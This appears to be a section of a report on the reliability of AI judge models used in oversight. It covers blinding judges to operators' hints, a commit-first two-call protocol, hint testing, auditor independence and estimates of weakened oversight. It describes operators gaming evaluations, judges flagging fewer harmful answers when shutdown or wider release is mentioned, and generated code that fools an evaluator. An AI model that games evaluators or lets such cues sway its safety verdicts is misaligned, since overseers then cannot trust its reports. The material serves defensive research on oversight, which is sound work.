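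## Withholding hints, recording a first verdict and checking the process

When an operator warns a judge about a hint, the judge still sees it. The operator can instead remove the hint or withhold it until the judge has recorded a verdict.

### What blinding can and cannot remove

Blinding means withholding any information the judge does not need for the verdict. In the heater company's pipeline, a line of code could delete the note "First-pass screen: unsafe" before the prompt reaches the judge, so that the judge cannot defer to it.

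Asking a model to act as if it had not seen something is a poor substitute for withholding it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also ran a blind version that mentioned neither. The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from their blind answers, measured in log-odds of "yes".

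| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted copy later in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions reduced some differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Even a redacted copy did not help while the original was still in the conversation, so a blinded judge needs a fresh session.

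The item can also reveal what the operator has removed. Christian and Mazor let the models write their own redacted prompts and send them to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never mentioned either explicitly in these prompts, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them, and Qwen left them in 78%. Writing style can reveal an author too. Brown and colleagues cite work in which models recognised and favoured their own output. An operator could check for such leaks by asking a separate model to guess the hidden information from the redacted item.

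Withholding too much information can also make a judge less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looked for errors in answers that were meant to be based on a source text. It caught 61% of the errors without the source and 92% with it, and its false alarms fell from 12.4 to 7.5 per error-free answer. When given the wrong source, it caught 76% of the errors, but its false alarms rose to 20.9 per error-free answer, so it was mostly just flagging more errors, real or not.

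Relevant context can make a judge's verdicts worse when it is incomplete. On a second set of items, the judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when given only the answer, 54% when also given the question, and 15% when given the background facts as well. Operators can't determine what context a judge needs by intuition alone, so they should compare versions of the prompt on items with known answers.

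Brown and colleagues object to blinding for a different reason: it also discards the notes that correct a judge's mistakes. They want a judge to credit a note only when the judge's own investigation confirms it. Showing the note late is one way to attempt this.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories

Forensic scientists developed a procedure for information that is useful but biasing. In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner receives the evidence first and the context in stages. For a fingerprint, it works roughly as follows:

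1. A case manager, who knows the whole case, decides what the examiner needs. A confession or a criminal record stays out of the examiner's file.
2. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene on its own and writes down its features.
3. The examiner then receives the suspect's print, compares the two and records a conclusion.
4. Any other relevant information follows in a planned order.
5. The examiner may revise an earlier entry, but the original stays on file with the reason for the change.

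The suspect's print is essential, but it comes second because an examiner who has already seen it may find matching features in a blurred mark. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory moved towards this linear order partly because an official inquiry found that examiners had reasoned in this circular way in the Madrid bombing case. An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of expert work. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A handwriting expert, for example, would study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

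The case manager has to see the biasing information to filter it, so they should not also give the verdict. In an AI pipeline, software can do most of this job by passing on only the fields the operator has approved.

Laboratories already use parts of the procedure. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that some crime laboratories give examiners only the information relevant to their task, and *Science serving justice* describes a risk-management tool already used to remove irrelevant case details.

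Most of the research behind these measures documents the problem they address. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. That finding is a reason to try unmasking, but it does not measure how many errors unmasking prevents. Some of the figures are also weak. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* mentions fingerprint examiners who changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing of a confession or an alibi. This figure appears to come from Dror and Charlton's small experiment, in which only two verdicts accounted for the difference from the control.

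Critics of withholding context argue that examiners who know more make more accurate decisions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* answers with a statistical model by Thompson, in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. Even a slightly lower threshold can considerably raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. The model assumes that context lowers the threshold and doesn't measure how often this happens in casework. The critics have a point about relevant context, so unmasking delays it instead of discarding it.

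### A two-call protocol for judge models

The same order can be applied to a judge model. According to the note in the heater example, a first screen marked the chatbot's answer unsafe.

1. Software removes the note and starts a fresh session. The judge receives the customer's message, the chatbot's answer, the rubric and the product manual.
2. The judge makes its checks and returns "safe" with its evidence. The software stores this record so that nobody can alter it.
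3. A second call receives the same material, the stored record and the note. The judge must say whether the note led it to any new evidence.
4. If the two verdicts agree, the verdict stands. If they differ, the item goes to a fresh check by a person or an unrelated model.
5. The checker receives the item and the disputed question, such as whether the answer tells the customer to unplug the heater before vacuuming it. The checker does not learn who raised the question or what either verdict was.
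6. The log keeps all the prompts and verdicts, and a random sample of the agreements also goes to the fresh check.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence on models, but there is evidence on several of its parts.

| Step | Evidence from models | What remains an extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean first call | Christian and Mazor showed that a fresh, blinded session differs from an instruction to ignore | Little, if the item does not leak the hint |
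| Verdict stored before the note appears | Experiments on judges that commit to an answer before comparing it with the one under review | That the benefit extends to operators' hints |
| Second call with the item in view | An experiment in which removing the item made verdicts worse | That a stored verdict protects against a note |
| Fresh check | An experiment that sent accepted claims to a check against references | That it works for disputes caused by hints |
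| Log of changes | None | All of it, from forensic practice |

The strongest evidence for having a judge commit to its own answer first comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). A judge checked answers to school mathematics problems without a reference answer. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it had to work through the problem with the proposed answer in view, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, which it could still see. The misleading influence was the proposed answer rather than an operator's note, so the result supports committing first but doesn't test whether doing so reduces the influence of hints.

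Committing first also has a built-in limit. If the judge solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The rate of false acceptance is therefore at most

1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems,

which was about 7% in Zhou's experiment. The bound offers little protection on tasks that the judge does badly.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) describes an automated process that repeatedly selected the code that scored best with an evaluator that included Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed whether the code worked. On one task, 90 and 93 of 96 programs in two runs scored well but failed the hidden tests. Both figures fell to zero when the judge committed to its own solution before scoring. On another task, the same change raised the figures from 37 and 41 to 50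 and 75, because the judge committed to a wrong solution and then rewarded programs that shared its mistake.

Gozel proposes checking beforehand whether the judge can solve the task, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. This is sensible, but the experiment supports it only modestly. Opus solved the first task in just one of three trial attempts, so committing to an answer first may have worked partly because that answer happened to be right.

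The second call should include the item as well as the stored record. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compare 1,500 pairs of answers. In one version, the judges wrote down the evidence in a first call, then chose a winner in a second call from that record alone. Agreement with human preferences was 4.3 and 5.6 percentage points lower than when they listed the evidence and gave the verdict in a single call. The judges also changed their verdicts more often when the order of the answers was swapped. Because the experiment removed the answers, froze the record and added a call all at once, we can't tell which change made the results worse. Lost detail is a plausible cause, and including the item in the second call is easy.

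A stored record does not bind the judge either. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* often ruled against evidence they had just listed, and pressure after a first verdict can overturn it. Christian and Mazor found some encouraging evidence when they had the two models settle disputes between a user and another person. Once GPT-4.1 learned what a blinded copy had decided, it followed that decision 79% of the time, though more often when the decision favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). The second call should therefore be able to flag a disagreement but not resolve it.

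A rough calculation shows what the fresh check adds. Suppose a judge gets 750 of 1,000 items right without notes, and the notes are right 70% of the time. Suppose also that notes in the second call flip 18% of the right verdicts they contradict and 30% of the wrong ones, the same rates as the expert note in Brown and colleagues' test without safeguards. The second call would overturn about 41 right verdicts and correct about 53 wrong ones.

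| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep the first verdict | 75.0% |
| Accept the second verdict | 76.2% |
| Send the 93 disagreements to a check that is right 80% of the time | 78.4% |

The check does better than the second verdict if it is right in more than about 56% of these disputes. That may be hard to achieve, because disputed items tend to be difficult. The flip rates come from judges that had not seen their own earlier verdict, and a stored verdict might lower both rates.

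Checking only disagreements misses the mistakes that both calls share. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small models claims with altered numbers or names. All three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent, about 3 times as often for altered numbers and 18 times as often for altered names. A rule that checks only disagreements would have missed all of these cases. When the models received trusted references, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. References found by an ordinary search still reduced false acceptances, but the panel also accepted fewer true claims.

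The checker should not be closely related to the first judge. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, found that among 18 models, judges were more likely to endorse wrong answers from models whose failures resembled their own (a correlation of about 0.5). Choosing a model from a different company does not guarantee independence, so an operator should compare the models' errors on the same items.

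### Routine hint tests

An operator can measure how well these safeguards work by planting false notes on items with known answers. A good design draws the hints at random, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did, and uses notes in both directions, as Brown and colleagues did.

The test begins with clean runs to identify the items the judge gets right. The judge then sees each of those items twice more, once with the same clean prompt and once with a false note added. The operator measures how often right verdicts become wrong in each condition. The difference is how much the note raises the harmful flip rate above chance. The operator could measure helpful flips in the same way, by adding true notes to items the judge got wrong.

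The notes should look like those in the real pipeline, with varied sources, wording and positions, and the items should be as hard as real ones. The operator also has to keep the false notes out of live records, or the test will create hints there.

The number of items depends on how small a difference the operator wants to detect. Suppose the operator will tolerate a harmful flip rate of 5% but wants to rule out 10%. With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.05, the usual approximation is

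n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The two constants allow a 5% chance of passing a judge whose true rate is 10%, and an 80% chance of passing one whose true rate is 5%. The resulting sample size is 183 right verdicts. An operator could round this up to 200 and pass the judge if no more than 12 become wrong. A judge with a true rate of 5% would then pass 80% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% about 3% of the time.

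This assumes every flip counts, including those due to chance. Subtracting the flips seen in repeat runs gives a fairer result but adds noise. The table uses a chance flip rate of 4% and a judge that is right on 75% of items.

| Purpose of the test | Right verdicts needed | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a total flip rate of 5% from 10% | 200 | 267 |
| Tell 5 points above chance from 10 points above chance | 360 | 480 |
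| Compare two judges with total flip rates of 5% and 10% | 435 for each judge | 580 for each judge |

These numbers are for testing one direction. Testing false notes of failure requires items that the judge correctly passes, and testing false notes of success requires items that it correctly fails, so testing both doubles the total. The test in the middle row then needs 960 items. If each verdict is the majority of three runs, the judge has to run about 7,200 times.

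By this standard, the published experiments can detect large effects but not small differences. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance data, the 95% interval for harmful changes (5.9% to 15.1%) is too wide to distinguish a tolerable judge from a poor one. Brown and colleagues had more than 690 correct verdicts for each judge, but fewer than 115 in most individual datasets.

The tolerance can differ between the two directions. For the heater company, a false note of success that gets dangerous advice approved is worse than a false note of failure that sends good advice back for review. The company could therefore set a limit of 5% for false notes of success and 10% for false notes of failure.

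### Operators who do not want to be checked

An operator who wants a particular verdict can get around these safeguards. They could repeat the first call, made without hints, until it returns that verdict, or run hint tests on one prompt and use a different one for real decisions.

Publishing the judge prompt lets outsiders see some of this. Gozel could examine 27 judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks because their developers publish them. In 24 of them, it made sense for the judge to commit to an answer in advance, but none required it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the answer already in view, the version that Zhou found ineffective. A copied typo showed that all nine came from the same original prompt. Gozel also found that an update to one package had removed the words "otherwise I WILL DIE" from two prompts. The phrase may only have been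 there to enforce a format, but outsiders could at least find it and ask about it.

However, an operator's software can add text that the published template doesn't show. The heater company's template could be impartial while its software adds "First-pass screen: unsafe" just before the call. A useful log therefore contains the full text of every call, its time and the model version, including calls whose verdicts the operator discarded. Gozel recorded each file's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone edits the text. Operators could do the same for their prompts before an evaluation starts. This would expose later edits, but an operator that controls the log could still leave calls out.

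Outside evaluators can write their own prompts and run the judge themselves, so the operator can't control what context is added. They may still have a reason to please the operator if the operator chooses and pays them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Existing rules required certified audit teams and limited how many years in a row a firm could audit the same plant, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. Yet 29% of audit readings under this system falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it typically cost to take the measurements.

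The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors received higher pay.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms taking part. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. According to 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, the regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

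The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat visits, for instance, would let auditors take the money and still please the plant.

A similar system for AI evaluation would have a central body assign evaluators to developers, pay the evaluators from a common fund and repeat a random share of their verdicts with clean prompts. This extrapolates from a very different industry, where an engineer can measure the same chimney again. Many verdicts about safety have no comparable measurement, so the central body would have to check evaluators partly with items whose answers are known.

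### What the law requires

Illinois will require independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law otherwise largely follows those of California and New York, which don't require such audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

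Each of these developers must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, the published documents that set out how it manages catastrophic risks. The first audit is due from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, although the developer may require on-site review and restrict copying.

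The auditor's report has to describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

These rules address only part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues studied. The developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire the same one again, and the Act does not require random assignment or repeat checks. The audit covers compliance with the framework and related disclosures, not the accuracy of individual verdicts. An auditor could ask for judge prompts if they were necessary for the audit, but the section does not require developers to publish those prompts, blind their judges or test the judges with false notes.

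Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since people tend to underestimate their own bias. If a company showed its reviewers the AI's verdict first, they could still adopt it despite being warned about automation bias.

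## Estimating the risk to an oversight process

Some hints will stay in judging prompts whatever safeguards an operator adopts, and some of those hints will be correct. The operator can use the measured flip rates to estimate roughly how the remaining hints, correct and incorrect, together affect accuracy.

### Accuracy with right and wrong hints

The estimate rests on six assumptions.

| Label | Assumption | How secure it is |
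|---|---|---|
| A | Each item has one correct verdict out of two | Reasonable for pass-or-fail tasks, but not for scores |
| B | The judge is right 80% of the time without a hint | A round figure, slightly above the 70.5% to 76.3% of the judges that Brown and colleagues tested |
| C | A contrary hint overturns 18% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones | Sonnet 4.6's rates in the test of safeguards, which include some chance changes |
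| D | A hint that agrees with the judge changes nothing | Untested, because the notes in that experiment always contradicted the judge |
| E | The hint and the judge err independently | Doubtful |
| F | Every item carries a hint | Unrealistic for most operators, and relaxed in the scenarios below |

As before, a is the judge's accuracy without hints, p the share of hints that are right, and h and b the harmful and helpful flip rates. Accuracy with hints is

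A(p) = a − a(1 − p)h + (1 − a)pb.

With the values in the table, this is 0.656 + 0.204p. The one-line warning lowered the flip rates to 5% and 12%, which gives 0.760 + 0.064p.

| Share of hints that are right | Accuracy without the warning | Accuracy with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.6% | 76.0% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| 70% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| 80% | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| 100% | 86.0% | 82.4% |
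| Break-even | 71% | 63% |

Hints raise accuracy above 80% only if more than about 71% of them are right, or about 63% with the warning. Accuracy is higher with the warning than without it if fewer than about 74% of hints are right.

The break-even point p* satisfies

p* / (1 − p*) = [a / (1 − a)] × (h / b).

If a judge gave up right and wrong verdicts equally readily, h would equal b, and hints would help only if they were more accurate than the judge. Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong verdicts more readily, so it can benefit from hints slightly less accurate than its own verdicts. The accuracy that hints need to break even rises with the judge's accuracy. At the same flip rates, it is 58% for a judge that is right 70% of the time and 84% for one that is right 90% of the time.

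The result is sensitive to assumption C. In the main experiment by Brown and colleagues, the same judge had a harmful flip rate of 11% and a helpful flip rate of 33%, which would lower the break-even point from 71% to 57%. Opus 4.7's harmful rate of 38% and helpful rate of 65% would put the break-even point at 70%. But if every hint were wrong, Opus's rates would reduce accuracy to 49%, against 66% in the first table. Two judges with nearly the same break-even point can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy when the hints are wrong.

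Assumption E fails in the one set of company data that allows a check. In the compliance system studied by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the old classifier and GPT-4.1, which was not shown the old label, were both wrong on 174 of 441 items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 114.

Shared mistakes leave fewer disagreements, so they reduce both the harm and the benefit of hints. If w is the share of items that both the hint and the judge get wrong, accuracy changes by

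b(1 − a − w) − h(1 − p − w).

If half the judge's mistakes fall on items where the hint is also wrong, the break-even point rises from 71% to 73%. If all the mistakes do, it rises to 80%, because the hint can no longer correct any of them.

### Missed answers per 10,000

The effect of stated consequences has to be calculated separately because they have no accuracy to measure. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of borderline HarmBench responses when the prompt stated no consequence and 23.3% when it mentioned a wider release. At those rates, mentioning a wider release would leave about 980 more of every 10,000 such responses unflagged.

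That is the largest drop among the paper's 72 results for the two safety benchmarks, and it comes from only about 150 responses, so it probably overstates the usual effect. The average drop across all three judges and three consequences corresponds to about 590 missed flags per 10,000 borderline answers on HarmBench and 130 on WildGuard. In their discussion, Gupta and colleagues link the fall to 23.3% with a threat of shutdown, but their detailed results show 30.8% for that prompt, or about 230 missed flags per 10,000.

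The risk also depends on what share of answers are borderline. If the share is 2%, a chatbot gives 500,000 answers for every 10,000 borderline ones. Borderline answers have no agreed verdict, so some of the missed flags would have been false alarms.

### Leniency and severity

The damage from a given number of changed verdicts can vary greatly with their direction, which an average over both directions hides. Opus 4.7 abandoned 43% of its correct passes after a note falsely reported failure, and 25% of its correct fails after a note falsely reported success. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10% and 12%.

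Suppose an operator tests 1,000 runs by an AI agent, of which 900 are sound and 100 flawed, and the judge gets 80% of each group right. At Opus 4.7's rates, adding a false note of failure to every sound run would make the judge fail about 310 more of them. Adding a false note of success to every flawed run would make it pass about 20 more. The false notes of success would do more damage overall only if approving a flawed run did over 15 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

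In safety testing the ratio could easily be that high. A false alarm leads to a review and perhaps a delay, while a missed failure may reach users. Developers also have a reason to investigate an unfavourable verdict but little reason to question a favourable one, so lenient errors are more likely to go uncorrected. Severity can still do harm, because reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss real failures.

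Leniency can also change a release decision without changing many verdicts. If a company allowed release only when its judge flagged fewer than 30% of borderline answers, the drop from 33.1% to 23.3% would change the result from fail to pass. Gupta and colleagues call even their average shifts substantial compared with the margins used in safety certification, but they don't cite any margin.

In content moderation, leniency leaves harmful posts online and severity removes legitimate ones. Users can appeal when their posts are removed, which gives the company some evidence of wrongful removals. The company learns of a harmful post it left online only if someone reports it.

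When a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, the pattern of the hints matters more than their direction. Suppose the judge rewards 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. Under assumptions C and D, a note of failure on every answer lowers those shares to 66% and 14%, and a note of success raises them to 86% and 34%. Either way, the gap shrinks to about 52 points, so the model still learns to prefer good answers, but more slowly.

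Selective hints are worse. If the heater company's first screen flags every answer that mentions electricity, good answers that mention it receive a reward 66% of the time, compared with 80% for other good answers. Training would then teach the chatbot to avoid mentioning it, even when the chatbot should warn about electricity.

### How common hints are

Nobody appears to have counted how many real judging prompts contain an earlier verdict or other leading context. Brown and colleagues write that such context is usual, but give no figure. The closest available count is *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), which analysed the components, placeholders and patterns of 2,163 prompt templates from open-source projects on GitHub. The templates come from language-model applications in general and date from January 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how often current judges receive hints. They also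 don't show what the software later puts into the placeholders.

In some published designs, developers supply such context on purpose. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tests a second-level judge that reassesses a first judgment. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) suggests having models summarise insights from previous evaluation sessions for use in later prompts. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) adds a scored example from the same category to anchor the judge's scale. That example concerns a different answer, so it works more like part of a rubric, but a badly scored example could still shift every later verdict.

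OpenAI has described a system of this kind that runs on real conversations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), judge models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then check whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might have caused the change. This directs them towards a fault, much as a leading question does.

The cue is probably informative, since such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. But the post does not describe a comparison in which the judges looking for violations were unaware of the user's mood, so the cue itself may have contributed to the doubling.

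These examples show that hints occur, but not how often. An operator can estimate the share of its own logged prompts that contain hints to within 5 percentage points by reading a random sample of about 400. Estimating the accuracy of those hints takes more work, because someone has to determine the right verdict for each item.

### Low, middle and high scenarios

Without a measured frequency, any estimate of the overall risk has to use invented inputs. The scenarios below keep assumptions A to E but replace the single judge with a panel of five that decides by majority. Without hints, each judge is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the others, so the panel is right 94.2% of the time.

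| Input or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items that carry a hint | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of hints that are right | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Judges who see the hint | One of five | All five | All five |
| Change in wrong verdicts per 10,000 items | 3 fewer | 126 more | 594 more |

A wrong hint that reaches all five judges lowers the panel's accuracy by 16.8 points, while a right one raises it by only 3.6, because an accurate panel has few mistakes to correct. Such hints help only if more than 82% of them are right.

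The next table changes one input of the middle scenario at a time. It also varies the judges' flip rates, which are the same in all three scenarios.

| Input changed | More favourable value | Extra wrong verdicts | Less favourable value | Extra wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items with a hint | 10% | 25 | 90% | 227 |
| Share of hints that are right | 80% | 24 | 50% | 330 |
| Judges who see the hint | One | 1 | All five | 126 |
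| Flip rates | Sonnet 4.6 with the warning | −6 | Opus 4.7 | About 490 |

Of the three inputs that define the scenarios, the hint's accuracy matters most, but the choice of judge and prompt matters more than any of them. This ranking depends on the range used for each factor, though at least the ranges for flip rates come from measurements.

The most generous assumption is that the judges err independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel of nine models, the majority would be right only about 83% of the time without hints. Correct hints would then have more mistakes to fix, so the number of errors added by hints would fall to about 32 in the middle scenario and 434 in the high one, though the panel would be less accurate overall.

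### From changed verdicts to weaker oversight

Oversight integrity is the degree to which verdicts used to supervise AI systems depend on the evidence and not on what the operator suggested. The argument that hints threaten it has four premises:

1. People who supervise AI systems rely on judges' verdicts.
2. Some of the prompts behind those verdicts contain hints.
3. Hints shift verdicts further than the information in them justifies.
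4. The usual checks miss many of the resulting errors.

If all four are true, supervision of AI systems depends partly on operators' suggestions.

The first premise is well supported. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents a widely available auditing tool in which a judge model scores transcripts on up to 38 built-in dimensions, including whether the tested system did something dangerous. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that other researchers, including the UK AI Security Institute, have adopted the tool. But people can rely on these scores to different degrees. A score that prompts a person to read the transcript has less influence than one that determines whether a model is released.

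The second premise depends on who the operator is. For accidental hints, the evidence shows only that they occur. A dishonest operator can add a hint whenever one would be useful, so in that case the premise doesn't depend on a survey of existing prompts. The same operator can also make the hints wrong where it matters, which corresponds to the 0% row in the first accuracy table.

Most objections concern the third premise. One is that hints have little effect when a judge can check the facts. Sonnet 4.6 supports this, with a harmful flip rate of 3% on software repairs, but Opus 4.7's rate of 37% on the same repairs shows that being able to check the facts is not enough to prevent harmful flips.

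Many code judges don't run the code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop: Auditing LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering*, had models choose between a good and a bad piece of code and added cues to the prompt. Across code generation, repair and test writing, several cues raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and substantially lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. A distraction, which is not a hint, also reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test writing from 77.5% to 62.5%. This drop shows how unstable a verdict can be, even on a task that a program could have checked.

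A second objection is that newer judges resist some cues. None of the five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested met the study's criterion for bias when told that a majority favored one answer. Alloula and colleagues also found that most safety judges kept most of their verdicts when given extra context, relevant or not.

The judges were less resistant, and changed their verdicts more often, when a request contained words that are rare in a large collection of training text. The researchers use word frequency as a rough proxy for what a judge already knows, and acknowledge that difficulty and other factors also matter. If the pattern holds for operators' hints, judges will be most suggestible about new kinds of behaviour, which are often the ones a safety test is meant to find.

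The strongest objection is that experimental notes are cruder than real ones. Few operators write that an expert has confidently found a failure when no expert has looked. The remark from a reviewer who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 7% of Sonnet 4.6's right verdicts and 14% of Qwen3-235B's, before any allowance for chance. Wrong labels in the company's compliance system overturned 10% of GPT-4.1's right verdicts, and 4% with a warning. If every hint were wrong, the 10% and 4% rates would reduce the accuracy of a judge that is right 80% of the time to about 72% and 77%. The objection therefore roughly halves the estimate. Real notes may also give reasons, which could make a wrong note more persuasive or its mistake easier to find.

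The fourth premise has partial support. Judges' explanations often omit the hint, and judges on a panel who all see the same hint can all make the same error. Operators sometimes send verdicts with low stated confidence to a person, which would catch some flips. In the database example, confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.70. In another case, an agent had called a museum's erhu, a Chinese fiddle, a huqin, which is the family of instruments that includes the erhu. Without a note, the judge accepted this answer in two of three runs, with a stated confidence of 0.82 in the quoted run. After a false note of failure, it rejected the answer in all three runs, with a stated confidence of 0.92 in the quoted run. A rule that sends only uncertain verdicts to a person would have missed that error.
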